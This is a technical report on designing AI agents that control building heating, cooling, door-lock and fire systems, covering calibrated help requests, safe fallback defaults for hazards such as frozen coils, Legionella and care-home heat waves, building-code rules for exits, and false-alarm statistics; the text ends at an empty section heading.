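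The reasoning behind the guarantee is short. If the new case comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 401 places in the combined order. The chance that it falls in the first 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%, and whenever it does, the right option is in the set. Nothing in this argument requires the model's probabilities to be accurate. A worse model just produces larger sets and more questions. (Strictly, the 85% is an average over possible collections of old cases. Ren and colleagues tightened the cutoff so that they could be 99% confident of reaching the target with the collection they had.)

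In one test, a real robot arm sorted three toy food items by a simulated person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. The robot made the right plan in 76% of trials, compared with 41% when it never asked for help. But it asked for help in 92% of trials, while a simpler method with the same success rate asked in all of them. Across their experiments, Ren and colleagues' method needed 10% to 24% less help than other methods. That reduction is useful, but a facilities manager might still find that the agent asks too often.

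Part of the problem is that the model's options may include some that can't work. *LBAP* (2024), a follow-up, adds a feasibility check to bring the model's confidence closer to its actual success rate. A building agent could similarly drop the option "raise the room's set point" when the reheat valve is already fully open.

The guarantee depends on conditions a building may not meet. Ren and colleagues assumed that the text given to the model described the scene correctly, that the robot could carry out the chosen action, and that the person helping answered correctly. Conformal prediction therefore suits ambiguous requests well, but it offers little protection against a frozen sensor or a mislabelled valve, because the description is wrong before the model sees it.

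Long tasks need extra care because each step changes what the agent sees next, so the steps are not independent draws from the same distribution. Ren and colleagues therefore treated a whole task as one case and scored it by the lowest confidence the agent gave to a correct step. If an engineer calibrates only single commands, there is no guarantee for a task that chains ten of them.

### A correct diagnosis with the wrong explanation

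All these measures need somebody to decide what counts as a right answer. In fault diagnosis, that is usually the name of the fault. Neubauer and colleagues describe a study in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on labelled faults in air handling units. Its accuracy on a standard benchmark rose from 29.5% to nearly 100%, and it stayed above 98% on units outside its training data. Yet the model could name the right fault and still explain its cause incorrectly.

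A person reading a report may need only the fault's name to start an inspection, but an agent that acts on its own explanation can do harm if that explanation is wrong. Suppose it correctly reports a stuck heating valve in one of the office's air handling units but blames the outdoor-air damper for the problem. It might then close the damper, leaving the valve stuck and the floor short of fresh air. This could happen even if its confidence in the fault's name were perfectly calibrated, so an engineer who wants to let an agent repair faults should score the proposed repair separately from the diagnosis.

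The high accuracy on air handling units didn't carry over to all equipment either. Chillers and the boxes that regulate airflow to individual rooms each needed separate training. Like accuracy, calibration measured on air handling units can't be assumed to hold for those machines.

### Why calibration can fail in an emergency

Emergencies are rare, so past data contain few of them. If one case in a thousand is an emergency, there is a 67% chance that a random sample of 400 contains none. Even when a fault did occur, the records may not show it. *Artificial Intelligence for HVAC Diagnostics Towards the Era of Large Language Models*, an article from REHVA, the federation of European heating and ventilation associations, notes that building data normally come without labels, and that someone has to identify and annotate each type of fault.

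An agent can also have a high average success rate and still fail in every emergency. If emergencies are one case in a thousand, failing all of them lowers the overall rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Conformal prediction has the same weakness, because its 85% is an average over all cases and the 15% of misses could include every emergency.

A higher target rate soon requires more data than the agent has. For a target of 99.9%, step 3 calls for the 401st of 400 scores, which doesn't exist, so the agent would have to keep every option and ask every time. The method needs at least 999 cases to do anything else at that target, and most of them would still be routine.

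An engineer could measure the agent's error rate in emergencies separately. To be 95% confident that this rate is below 1%, they would need about 300 independent emergency cases without an error. No office building has had 300 fires or cooling failures, so most of the cases would have to come from simulation, and the result would depend on how realistic the simulation was.

Conditions in an emergency also differ from those in which the engineer measured the agent. A power failure can freeze several sensors together, stop equipment and bring in dozens of contradictory messages within minutes. Conformal prediction requires the old cases and the new one to come from the same source, and here they no longer do. The agent may still report 95% confidence when that figure is no longer accurate. For hazards like these, an engineer should choose the default action in advance and make sure that it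 doesn't depend on the agent noticing that it is unsure.

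## Safe default actions for heating, ventilation and cooling

A default that protects against some hazards can make others worse. If the heating valve on one of the office's air handling units loses power in January, it should open so that hot water keeps flowing through the coil. ASHRAE's *Design and Application of Controls*, a handbook chapter from the American society of heating and cooling engineers, describes this as usual in cold regions. In August, with the boiler on, the same open valve would heat a building that people are trying to cool.

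Equipment is therefore fail-safe only for a specified hazard in a specified situation, meaning that a failure in that situation leaves it in a state that avoids that hazard. The failure can still cause other harm. For example, a unit that shuts down to protect its coil can leave people without fresh air. Some rooms have no state that is safe when equipment fails, so they need backup equipment.

Most of the recommendations below come from established building engineering. Tests of building-control agents support only the handover to a simpler controller, and those tests took place in simulation.

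### Four kinds of default

The default action can be to stop the equipment, hold the last values, return to a fixed schedule or continue at reduced capacity.

Heating equipment can be dangerous if its parts are shut off in the wrong order. An electric duct heater that stays on after its fan stops can start a fire, so ASHRAE calls for an interlock that cuts the heater's power when the fan's power is cut. In a converter that uses steam to heat water, the steam valves should close while the pump keeps running, because leftover heat could otherwise force open the pressure relief valve. An agent that responded to trouble by switching off every motor would be relying on the interlock to prevent a fire in the duct heater, and by stopping the converter's pump it could force open the relief valve.

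Holding the last values works well when another controller keeps the system within safe limits. In *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels* (2026), a language model adjusts how a radio system divides its power among channels. If the model fails, a conventional algorithm keeps using the last valid settings and still enforces the power limit. Holding a room set point is similar because the local control loop keeps regulating the room, but no such loop corrects a damper held in position.

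Doing nothing usually means holding the last values, and the effect depends on what the plant was doing. Suppose the agent crashes at 6 p.m. on a Friday when it is −5 °C outside. If the boiler was on, the office wastes gas all weekend. If the agent had just switched it off for a test, the rooms start cooling from 21 °C. With the 20-hour time constant assumed earlier, the average room reaches 0 °C at about 3 a.m. on Sunday, and pipes in outside walls freeze sooner. ASHRAE recommends night heating to about 13–16 °C to prevent this. A local thermostat set to 13 °C would turn the heating on before 1:30 a.m. on Saturday, provided the agent's old command didn't block it.

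A fixed schedule doesn't depend on the agent's last action. Bhatt and colleagues used fallback rules that work this way and take over immediately, without a second request to the model. But a schedule doesn't adjust for conditions its programmer didn't expect, such as a heat wave.

One safe default is to continue at reduced capacity, keeping the essential service and dropping the rest. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025), a proposal for overseeing automated control in cities, describes a fallback for buildings that keeps temperature and air quality within bounds and cancels deep energy-saving cuts when vulnerable people are present.

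A system can also step down through several defaults. *JW-ASTClaw* (2026) describes a solar telescope designed to switch from a remote language model to a local one, then to fixed rules and finally to manual observation. Three failed connection checks in a row trigger the first step, and one successful call restores full operation. This is a lenient test for returning control, and in a building with an unreliable connection, control could switch back and forth all day. The test should be much stricter after a freeze alarm. *MIL-HDBK-1003/3*, a US military design handbook, calls for the fan to stay off until the freezing condition is corrected and somebody resets the switch by hand.

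### Freezing coils and stale air

A coil can freeze even when the average air temperature looks safe, because badly mixed air may leave one corner below freezing. Air handling units therefore often have a freezestat, a long sensing tube that trips if any short section gets too cold, typically at 38 °F (about 3 °C). According to ASHRAE, the freezestat can raise an alarm or, through its own wiring, close the outdoor-air damper or stop the fan. An agent that measures a safe average temperature shouldn't be able to override the freezestat.

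Closing the damper leaves people with less fresh air. According to Engineered Systems' *Protect Your Cooling Coils* (2001), closing it was once among the most popular ways to protect chilled-water coils, until a new standard greatly increased the outdoor air that buildings need. If ten people in a 250-cubic-metre room each breathe out about 18 litres of carbon dioxide an hour, and no fresh air comes in, the concentration rises by about 720 parts per million each hour. The room gets stuffy, but there is time to restore the heating and reopen the damper.

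However, ASHRAE notes that a building's minimum outdoor air sometimes also supplies a burner. In that case, closing the damper could deprive the flame of oxygen and produce carbon monoxide. An engineer should check where the burner gets its air before making a closed damper the default.

### Boilers, carbon monoxide and refrigerant

A boiler's safe default is to stop burning. Its safety controls, usually fitted at the factory, shut it down if the flame fails or the water gets too hot. ASHRAE requires any controls added later to leave these safety controls working in every mode. A US standard requires boilers below about 3.7 megawatts to have a manual shutdown switch just outside the boiler room door. The agent should have no way to reset a boiler after a flame failure, because repeated attempts to relight it can let unburned gas build up.

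Carbon monoxide has no smell, so people can't check a detector's reading for themselves. The detector should stop the burner and sound the alarm directly, without waiting for the agent to judge whether the reading is plausible. A false alarm would shut off the heat unnecessarily, but the Friday calculation suggests that an office can usually go without it for several hours.

When refrigerant leaks, the compressor should stop and a suitable exhaust fan should run, because the gas can displace the air in a plant room and some refrigerants burn. The concentration that should trigger these actions depends on the refrigerant and the room, so the engineer has to take it from the applicable code and the manufacturer's documents.

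Return water that is too cool slowly damages a non-condensing boiler, because it lets moisture from the flue gas condense and corrode the metal. ASHRAE gives 60 °C as the typical minimum return temperature for these boilers. A condensing boiler is built to handle condensation and runs more efficiently with cooler water. Lowering the office boiler to 50 °C therefore either saved gas or damaged the boiler, depending on its type, and the agent can't choose a default water temperature until it knows the type.

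### Hot water and Legionella

Saving energy on hot taps and showers carries a less visible risk. Legionella bacteria, which cause a pneumonia that can be fatal, multiply in water between 20 °C and 45 °C, according to HSE's *Managing legionella in hot and cold water systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator. The bacteria do not survive above 60 °C. HSE's limits make a clear default:

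- Store hot water at 60 °C or higher.
- Distribute it at 50 °C or higher.
- Keep cold water below 20 °C.

HSE's *Hot and cold water systems* specifies that hot water should reach 50 °C at the tap within a minute, or 55 °C in healthcare buildings. CDC's *Controlling Legionella in Potable Water Systems* gives nearly the same figures for the United States, with storage above 60 °C and circulation at no less than 49 °C.

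An agent that lowered the tank to 45 °C would save energy and might get no complaints, so the change could go unnoticed for weeks. If the heater is switched off, there is some time to respond. A 300-litre tank that loses 2 kWh a day takes about three days to cool from 60 °C to 45 °C in a 20 °C room if nobody uses it, but less if hot water is drawn and cold water replaces it. Very hot water can scald, so HSE advises fitting mixing valves close to the taps where that is a risk. HSE also calls for flushing rarely used outlets at least weekly, so if an agent shuts down an empty floor, somebody still has to go there and run the taps.

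### Server rooms

If a server room loses cooling, the agent may have only minutes to act. In a 100-cubic-metre room, equipment giving off 10 kilowatts of heat warms the air by about 5 °C a minute at first. Walls and metal racks slow the rise, but not enough to allow a long investigation.

In a server room, the default is to keep the cooling running under its local controller and call someone. An office schedule that reduces cooling at night would be wrong because the servers keep running. If one sensor reads 34 °C and the other 22 °C, extra cooling wastes a little electricity, while waiting could damage the equipment. If the cooling has failed, the agent's commands to it won't help, and the remaining option is to shut down the less important servers. The temperature at which shutdowns begin should come from the equipment's manufacturer.

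### Isolation rooms and laboratories

A negative-pressure isolation room removes more air than it supplies, so that germs from an infectious patient don't drift into the corridor. A positive-pressure room does the reverse to protect a patient who is vulnerable to infection. If the agent's default is to stop the fans, both rooms lose their protection almost immediately.

Negative-pressure and positive-pressure rooms each need a backup fan and their own default action until that fan starts. If the exhaust fails in a negative-pressure room, the supply must stop too, because it would otherwise push contaminated air into the corridor. If the supply fails in a positive-pressure room, the exhaust must stop. Because the two room types need opposite commands, an agent that relies on a wrong label will give the wrong one. Local controls should carry out these default actions.

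An agent also shouldn't react to every pressure reading. ASHRAE explains that readings jump when doors open or the wind gusts, and that holding a fixed difference between two airflows gives steadier control, although the actual pressure can then drift. Holding that airflow difference can therefore be a good default if a local loop maintains it. Holding fan speeds constant is worse because the airflow changes as filters clog.

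In laboratories, the default of keeping exhaust running can conflict with the default of stopping a fan to protect its heating coil from freezing. A fume hood is a ventilated cabinet that draws chemical vapours away from the person using it, so its exhaust has to keep running. The replacement air usually comes from a separate fan with its own heating coil and freezestat. On a very cold day, the freezestat can stop this fan to keep the coil from freezing. The exhaust then runs without enough replacement air, so the hoods draw less air and some doors become hard to open.

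The best remedy is to prevent the trip, and ASHRAE recommends starting the hot water and confirming that heat is available before the damper opens and the fan starts. If the freezestat trips anyway, an alarm should signal people to stop work and close the hoods. An engineer might reasonably risk a damaged coil for a few more minutes of airflow, but must decide this at the design stage because a standard freezestat will stop the fan regardless of what is in the hoods.

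### A heat wave in a care home

Suppose an agent that controls the heating, cooling and outdoor-air dampers in a care home fails on a 34 °C afternoon. Shutting down the equipment would stop the cooling. Keeping the last settings may be no better, because dampers opened wide for cool night air would now let in hot air. *Supporting vulnerable people before and during hot weather*, official guidance for social care managers in England, similarly advises closing windows when it is hotter outside than inside.

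The fixed schedule can be the worst choice. During one spell of exceptional heat, the care providers' association HCPA asked care homes to check that automatic timers had not switched the heating on.

Reduced capacity could mean cooling only part of the building. The English guidance calls for a cool room or area that can stay below 26 °C, and Ontario once required homes without air conditioning in residents' rooms to provide one cooled area for every 40 residents. But some residents can't get to a cooled area. Katz, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Air Conditioning in Nursing Homes and Mortality During Extreme Heat*, point out that many residents are confined to bed or have dementia, and that some had to stay in their rooms during outbreaks of disease.

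A better default is to lock the heating off, leave the cooling under local thermostat control, cut outdoor air to the ventilation minimum while it is hotter outside than inside, and call staff immediately. Staff may use fans, but the English guidance warns against them above 35 °C, when they can raise body temperature.

Cooling appears to save lives. Katz and colleagues studied 73,578 deaths of nursing home residents in Ontario. On extremely hot days, the odds of death were 11% higher in homes without air conditioning and 3% higher in homes with it. The homes without it were also older and more crowded, which may explain some of the difference.

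On 10 September 2017, Hurricane Irma cut power to the central air conditioner at the Rehabilitation Center at Hollywood Hills, a Florida nursing home, but the building never lost main power, according to Healthcare Facilities Today. Residents began dying on 13 September. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that state regulators found temperatures had reached 99 °F (37 °C). Twelve residents died, or 14 by the count in *Erratum* (2019), a correction from the US public health agency. An agent that checked only for mains power would have detected no fault, so the default action has to respond to room temperature.

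US federal rules (eCFR) require nursing homes first certified after October 1990 to stay between 71 °F and 81 °F (about 22–27 °C). The Ohio Administrative Code's *Temperature regulation in homes* requires a home outside that range to assess the situation immediately, monitor residents at risk and normally complete repairs within 48 hours. At Hollywood Hills, the deaths began about three days after the cooling failed, so a two-day repair deadline doesn't remove the need to move residents or cool them in the meantime.

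Moving nursing home residents has its own dangers. Skarha, Gordon and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*, cite earlier hurricanes in which evacuated residents died at higher rates than those who stayed. They also found about 25% higher odds of death within a week among residents of Florida nursing homes that lost power during Irma. They couldn't tell how long most outages lasted, and an outage affects more than cooling. Whether to evacuate is a medical decision, and the agent should give staff as much time as possible to make it.

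### Choosing a default

The most important difference between these cases is how fast the harm develops. In a server room it can take only minutes, so the default action can't depend on a person responding. A water tank takes days to cool, which leaves plenty of time to ask someone. Whether the harm can be undone matters almost as much. A stopped boiler can be restarted, but a burst coil has to be replaced, and stopping a laboratory's exhaust may expose someone to fumes before anyone can switch it back on.

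The same temperature can be a nuisance to office workers and a danger to people who are frail or can't leave, so the agent should assume by default that vulnerable people are present unless it has good evidence that they aren't. The engineer also has to know which protections work without the agent. A coil with a tested freezestat can tolerate a mistaken set point that would destroy an unprotected coil.

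The table applies these considerations. The times are rough planning estimates, and each building needs its own.

| System | Hazard | Default | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air handling unit | Frozen coil | Open heating valve; freezestat closes damper or stops fan | Minutes |
| Empty office in winter | Frozen pipes | Local thermostat holds at least 13 °C | Several hours to a day |
| Boiler | Overheating, carbon monoxide | Safety controls stop burner; person resets | Seconds to minutes |
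| Occupied office | Stale air | Keep minimum outdoor air | About an hour |
| Refrigerant plant room | Leak | Stop compressor, run exhaust, keep people out | Seconds to minutes |
| Hot water supply | Legionella | Store at 60 °C, distribute at 50 °C | Days |
| Server room | Overheating | Keep cooling on; shut down servers if it fails | Minutes |
| Isolation room | Airborne infection | Keep direction of airflow; start backup fan | Seconds |
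| Laboratory | Toxic fumes | Keep exhaust and heated replacement air on; stop work | Seconds |
| Care home in a heat wave | Heat illness | Heating off, cooling on, staff called | Hours or less |

Fans and dampers that also control smoke must give way to the fire panel's commands, whatever the table says.

### The cost of caution

Cautious defaults use energy, and operators who find the building in fallback mode every morning may switch the agent off. Neubauer and colleagues describe trust as a barrier to automated control because operators need to understand, override and audit its decisions. The worry is therefore reasonable, but without studies of routine use, there is little evidence of how often operators would switch the agent off.

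The extra energy that a default uses depends mostly on how often it applies and how much of the building it covers. At the fallback rate that Bhatt and colleagues recorded, even doubling energy use in the affected steps would raise the total by only about 0.07%. An agent that fell back at any uncertainty could use much more energy. If it did so 10% of the time, the same doubling would add 10%, more than the roughly 7% that GPT-5 saved in the simulation by Shioda and colleagues.

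An engineer can avoid most of that cost by setting defaults separately for each zone and hazard. If the agent is unsure about one of forty rooms with similar energy use, and only that room falls back to its default, the extra cost drops from 10% to 0.25%. A meeting room can hold its set point for an hour while the server room goes straight to full cooling. The operator's screen should show which default is active and why, so that an operator who disagrees can change that default without stopping the agent.

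Separate defaults take more work to design, and they can conflict where zones share equipment. All the office's air handling units use the same boiler, so when one unit needs hot water to protect its coil, this affects how the boiler runs for every floor. For each shared machine, the engineer has to decide in advance which hazard takes priority and then test the defaults together.

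## Safe default actions for doors and fire systems

A fail-safe electric lock uses power to stay locked, so it unlocks when the power goes off. A fail-secure lock uses power to unlock, so it stays locked when the power goes off. These terms usually describe only the outside of the door. According to *FAQs about Fail Safe and Fail Secure* (2022) on iDigHardware, a website about door hardware and building codes, most products of both kinds let people out at any time, including during a fire, because the inside handle works mechanically and doesn't need power.

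Fail-secure locks are more common on doors that control only entry, because a fail-safe lock on a street door would let anyone in during a power cut.

The agent trials described earlier did not involve doors or fire alarms, so the recommendations below come from building codes and fire engineering.

### Leaving and entering

An engineer can resolve most of the apparent conflict between safety and security by setting separate defaults for leaving and entering. People should always be able to leave, and the door should stay locked to anyone without permission to enter. An ordinary door with a fail-secure lock and a mechanical inside handle meets both requirements.

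Most US states adopt the International Building Code (IBC) or its companion fire code, often with local changes. According to iDigHardware's *Catching Up* (2025), the 2024 editions require a door with access control either to open readily from inside, without a key or special knowledge, or to meet extra rules for special locking arrangements.

Suppose the ten-storey office has an ordinary street door. If the agent locks it by mistake at noon, visitors have to wait outside, but everyone inside can still leave. If the agent crashes, the door's own controller keeps checking cards against its list. Unlocking the door for an intruder is the more serious mistake, so when in doubt the agent should leave it locked from the outside.

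Electromagnetic locks need more care because a person inside can't leave until something cuts the magnet's power. That can be a switch in the door handle, or a sensor that detects someone approaching, with a push button as a backup. Under the 2024 rules, as described in a February column in iDigHardware's *Decoded* (2026) series, both types of lock must release when they lose power. The sensor type must also release when the building's fire alarm activates, and stay unlocked until somebody resets the alarm. An agent shouldn't have a command that keeps the magnet on regardless of the sensor, because it could lock people in.

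People leave a floor by entering the stair, but if smoke gets into the stair, they have to get back onto a floor. The 2024 IBC therefore requires locks on the stair side of stair doors to release on a signal from the fire command centre, on a fire alarm, or when the power fails. The doors must unlock without unlatching, so that the handle works but the latch still holds the door closed against the fire.

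"Unlock" and "open" are different commands on a fire door. If an agent holds the latch back all afternoon to let deliveries through, the door may not stay shut in a fire. iDigHardware recommends connecting such a lock to the fire alarm so that the latch springs out again when the alarm starts.

Releasing the stair doors makes a building somewhat less secure. A designer of an office building with several tenants complained to iDigHardware that the rule would give each company's staff access to the other companies' floors, and the site confirmed this. In the ten-storey office, every alarm or power cut would open all the floors to anyone already in the stairs. Cameras or a guard can reduce that risk without locking anyone in a smoky stair.

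### Rules for delayed exits

Some doors stay locked for 15 seconds after someone pushes the bar, while an alarm sounds at the door. The delay gives shop staff time to respond to a thief. A June column in iDigHardware's *Decoded* (2026) series compares the IBC's rules for these doors with those of NFPA 101, the Life Safety Code.

| Rule | IBC | NFPA 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 15 seconds, or 30 with official approval | The same |
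| Fire signals that end the delay at once | Sprinklers or automatic fire detection | Sprinklers, one heat detector, or at most two smoke detectors |
| Power loss | Opens at once | Opens at once |
| Remote release switch | Required | Not required |
| Delayed locks on one escape route | One in most buildings; two in some institutions, with a combined delay of up to 30 seconds | No limit in most buildings |
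| Rearming after the delay has run out | By hand | By hand |

The countdown to unlocking must begin after a push of no more than three seconds. The Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *Section 1010 Doors, Gates and Turnstiles (Fire Code)* describes it as irreversible, so an agent must have no way to cancel it. The agent also should not rearm the lock afterwards, because rearming by hand gives security staff a chance to find out why somebody tried to leave and whether the door is safe to lock again.

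A backup battery can keep a door locked when the power fails. If the lock has its own battery and the fire alarm runs out of power first, the alarm can no longer send the release signal and the door stays locked. iDigHardware recommends one shared standby supply for both.

EN 13637, a voluntary European standard for electrically controlled exits, allows longer delays. According to *Enhancing Building Safety*, a guide from DHF, the British trade body for doors and hardware, the standard has grades with no delay, a 15-second delay and a delay of up to 180 seconds. In the 180-second grade, security staff can also use a central management system to deny exit altogether, to keep people away from a dangerous escape route. An agent connected to that central system should have no access to this function. The standard applies only to a complete system, so an engineer should ask the manufacturer whether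 the system would still comply before connecting an agent.

A separate British standard, BS 7273-4, covers how a fire alarm releases doors. Northern Ireland Fire & Rescue Service's *Door Release Mechanisms* (2021) describes its three categories:

- Category A releases the door on any fault that could prevent release in a fire, and within two minutes if the fire alarm loses power.
- Category B releases it on a power failure or a fault in the critical signal path.
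- Category C gives that protection only as far as the connection to the access controller.

Shops, hotels and hospitals generally need Category A for locked exits, while an office with trained staff may use any of the three categories. Category C is a poor choice for an office where an agent controls the doors. The agent's commands normally pass through the access controller, so if the agent overloads or misconfigures that controller, the fire alarm's release signal might not reach the lock.

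These rules change every few years. BSI has again amended the British standard, *Code of practice for the operation of fire protection measures* (2015), since the fire service wrote its guide, and the International Code Council's *2027 International Building Code* was due in October 2026. Local law determines which edition applies.

### Where safety and security really conflict

The International Building Code (IBC) lets memory care, maternity and children's units in hospitals lock their exit doors because some patients would be in danger if they left alone. According to iDigHardware, these doors must normally unlock when sprinklers or smoke detectors activate, when the power fails, and when staff use a switch that cuts power to the lock. Psychiatric and cognitive treatment areas don't have to meet any of these three requirements, nor do nurseries with a system to prevent abduction. Patients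 there depend on clinical staff to let them out, so all clinical staff must be able to unlock the doors.

Releasing the doors on every fault can be harmful, as the British guidance explains. Under Category A, a minor fault, or a technician taking a detector off its base, could unlock a ward's doors and let a resident with dementia walk out unsupervised. Northern Ireland Fire & Rescue Service therefore accepts Category B in some wards, after a risk assessment that involves care or medical staff. In such a ward, an agent should tell staff at once where the alarm is and which doors are still locked. It should never change which faults release a door.

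Prisons depend on staff even more. New York City's building rules, published by American Legal Publishing, let places of detention install delayed exits without the special review that other buildings need. If officers have to unlock cells one at a time, the speed of an evacuation depends on how many are on duty. At 20 seconds per cell, one officer would take almost seven minutes to open 20 cells. An agent can help by calling more officers early, but the people in charge should decide whether to release prisoners and where to send them.

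An armed intruder creates a different conflict, because the safest response may be to stay put. On 14 February 2018, a gunman killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida, and the fire alarm went off during the attack. Nobody had used a pull station, and the MSDHS Public Safety Commission's *Draft Findings & Recommendations* (2019), from the official inquiry, attributes the alarm to muzzle flash, gun smoke or dust from the ceiling. Early reports wrongly suggested that the gunman had pulled the alarm to draw students out, and Campus Safety's *Fact Check* (2025) found that claim still circulating at security conferences.

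The alarm still put people in danger. The commission found that the teachers who evacuated their classrooms had heard the alarm first, while those who hid had heard gunfire first. The first lockdown call came 3 minutes and 16 seconds after the first shots.

Teachers could lock the classroom doors only from outside, and they were reluctant to step into the hall. The 2027 IBC requires classroom doors to have locks that work from inside, which keep an intruder out while letting people leave. People still have to decide whether to leave or hide. An agent can tell those in charge that a detector has tripped close to reported gunshots. If an authorised person orders a lockdown, the agent could lock doors against entry, but never in a way that stops people leaving.

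Someone might also set off a false alarm to open doors. If the street doors are fail-secure, they stay locked from outside, so a false alarm mainly helps someone already inside. The 2024 IBC limits this further by letting some lift-lobby doors stay locked when the only signal comes from a manual pull station. A commenter on iDigHardware says the rules on delayed exits leave out pull stations for the same reason, since a shoplifter could otherwise pull one to skip the delay.

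In a real fire, the fire panel releases the exits by itself, so the agent has no reason to unlock them because of a message about a fire, which someone could have forged to get the doors opened. Once the doors are released, the agent can send a guard to them and watch them by camera, but it shouldn't lock them again on suspicion.

### A fire alarm, step by step

Suppose a fire starts on the office's sixth floor. The steps below mostly follow the Los Angeles Fire Department's *Policy for Sequence of Operations* for high-rise buildings, revised in June 2026.

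1. A detector senses smoke. In a common type, smoke scatters a beam of light inside the detector. Some detectors send a measured value to the fire panel, whose software decides whether it amounts to an alarm, as NFPA explains. Heat, a pull station or water flowing through a sprinkler pipe can also start the sequence.
2. The panel alerts the fire control room and a staffed station elsewhere. In new high-rises, it sounds the alarm on the fire floor and the floors directly above and below.
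3. If the smoke is in a lift lobby or shaft, the lifts return to a set floor. They do this because water from a sprinkler could short a call button and bring a car to the fire, where its doors would open, as Elevator World's *Fire Alarm Systems and Elevator Interaction* describes.
4. Fire doors that magnets hold open swing shut, and locked exit and stair doors unlock.
5. The ordinary air handling units stop, smoke dampers close, and fans start blowing air into the stairs.
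6. Sprinkler heads open where it gets hot enough. Some special rooms use gas instead.

The panel triggers the second to fifth steps almost together, and a sprinkler may open before any detector trips. The details also vary by place. The City of Little Rock's *Fire Alarm Sequence of Events Generic Checklist* calls for the lifts to be recalled on most alarms, including pull stations, while Los Angeles recalls them only for the lobby and shaft detectors. An agent that has learned the sequence in one building could mistake normal behaviour in another for a fault.

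The word "release" is also ambiguous, because releasing a held-open fire door closes it, while releasing a locked exit lets people open it. An agent that reads "door release active" on the network needs to know which kind of door it is before it reports anything to staff.

### Why some fans stop and others start

An ordinary ventilation fan can carry smoke from the sixth floor to other floors through shared ducts, so the panel stops it. A stair fan blows clean air into the staircase, and the air leaking out around the doors makes it hard for smoke to get in. Other fans draw smoke out of large spaces such as atriums.

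NFPA 92, the US standard for smoke control, uses the term "containment systems" for those that use pressure to hold smoke back and "management systems" for those that keep large spaces usable. It also distinguishes equipment dedicated to smoke control from equipment shared with the HVAC system. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Integration* quotes this second distinction from the 2015 edition, which NFPA has since revised. In a building with shared equipment, a fan that the agent is using for fresh air could be clearing smoke five minutes later.

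The order of commands matters too. If a fan starts before its dampers open, the pressure can damage ducts and make doors so hard to open that people can't get out, according to *How Smoke Control Systems Protect Buildings*, by the engineering consultancy Rimkus. Opening a door 0.9 metres wide and 2 metres high against a pressure difference of 50 pascals takes a push of about 50 newtons near the handle, plus whatever the door closer adds. At 250 pascals it takes about 245 newtons, the force needed to lift 25 kilograms. An agent that adjusts one damper during a fire to deal with a comfort complaint could change the pressure on a stair door several floors away.

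Firefighters need to be able to override all of this. The Code of Massachusetts Regulations' *Fire-fighter's smoke control panel* gives their switches priority over every other control in the building, automatic or manual. The switches can override freezestats, which stop fans when the incoming air is cold enough to freeze a coil. A fan clearing smoke in winter may pull in air that cold, but clearing smoke from a stair matters more than preventing a burst coil. The switches can also override duct smoke detectors, which would otherwise stop an exhaust fan when they detect the smoke it is removing.

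Firefighters also need equipment to stay as they set it. If an agent restarted a fan to bring in fresh air, the fan could push smoke towards a crew that had planned its route around the earlier airflow. Other controls can operate the equipment again only after firefighters return its switch to AUTO. An agent should stop sending commands to fans, dampers and locks as soon as an alarm begins. It should start again only after a person has reset the alarm, checked that those switches are on AUTO and handed control back.

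NFPA 72 covers the link between the fire alarm and equipment such as dampers and door releases. According to Electrical Contractor's *Safety*, the standard's 2016 edition defined emergency control functions as those the alarm system starts to make occupants safer or limit the spread of a fire's harmful effects. That definition includes dampers and door releases even when the building management system operates them.

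### Why an agent should not release gas

Sprinkler water damages computers and ceilings but rarely hurts anyone. Gas systems can be much more dangerous. Carbon dioxide systems typically fill at least a third of a room with the gas, which can knock people unconscious within a minute and kill them. Nitrogen and argon systems put out fires by lowering the oxygen level. Any gas that enters a sealed room quickly can also build up damaging pressure. Gas systems therefore usually sound a warning and wait before they discharge.

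An agent might conclude from a camera and the door records that a server room is empty, but neither would show a technician who came in with a colleague's card and is lying behind a rack. So the agent should leave the release of fire suppressant to the certified system and to people at the room.

Extinguishing gas also changes the default for the server room. In Los Angeles, air handling shuts down when a special extinguishing system activates, and one benefit is that the gas stays in the room. An agent following the rule to keep a server room cool might restart the ventilation and blow the gas out. It can shut down servers instead, which reduces the heat without moving air.

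### An alarm that is usually false

Suppose the office has one real fire in 50 years and two false alarms a year. That makes 100 false alarms for each fire, so the chance that a given alarm is real is 1 in 101, or about 1%.

An agent that always predicted "false alarm" would be right 100 times out of 101, but evacuating can still be the better choice. An evacuation causes the same disruption whether or not there is a fire, while ignoring the alarm does serious harm in the one case where the fire is real. If evacuating prevents that harm, people should evacuate whenever the harm is more than about 100 times as bad as the disruption of one evacuation.

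If 500 people each lose half an hour, and an hour of their time is worth $60, an evacuation costs $15,000. The break-even cost of an ignored fire is then about $1.5 million. US regulators typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so evacuation is worthwhile if ignoring fires would kill an average of at least one person per seven fires. In a full ten-storey building, it would probably kill more than that.

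A second detector can change the odds. Suppose it trips within three minutes in 80% of real fires but only 2% of false alarms. If it trips, the chance of a fire rises from 1% to about 29%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 0.2%, and evacuation is still right when an ignored fire is more than about 490 times as bad as an evacuation. The earlier warning about shared faults also applies, because dust from building work can trip two detectors at once.

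### Could an agent filter out false alarms?

People who have evacuated for eight false fire alarms may ignore the ninth alarm. The best argument for letting an agent silence false alarms is that, if it silenced most of them, people might take the remaining alarms more seriously.

Suppose the agent filters alarms, dismissing 90 of the 100 false ones but with a 5% chance of dismissing the real fire. If we count only the time saved, the filter is worthwhile if a missed fire costs less than 1,800 evacuations, or $27 million. Three deaths would exceed that. Suppose also that false alarms have taught half the occupants to stay at their desks, and that only a tenth would stay with the filter. If the loss in a fire is proportional to the number of people who stay, the expected loss is half the maximum without the filter and about 15% of the maximum with it, so on these figures the filter is better.

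The result depends on how many people ignore alarms and what share of real fires the agent would dismiss. The owner can measure the first by watching how people respond to the next few alarms. The second is much harder to establish because one building has far too few fires. Data from many buildings would help, but an agent that did well elsewhere might still fail with this building's detectors.

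An agent can also reduce false alarms without dismissing any real ones. For example, it could find in the alarm history that a detector outside the sixth-floor kitchen causes most of the false alarms, and ask a technician to replace or move it. If this cuts false alarms from two a year to one every two years, the share of alarms that are real rises from 1% to about 4%, which gives people a better reason to respond.

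### Delayed and verified alarms

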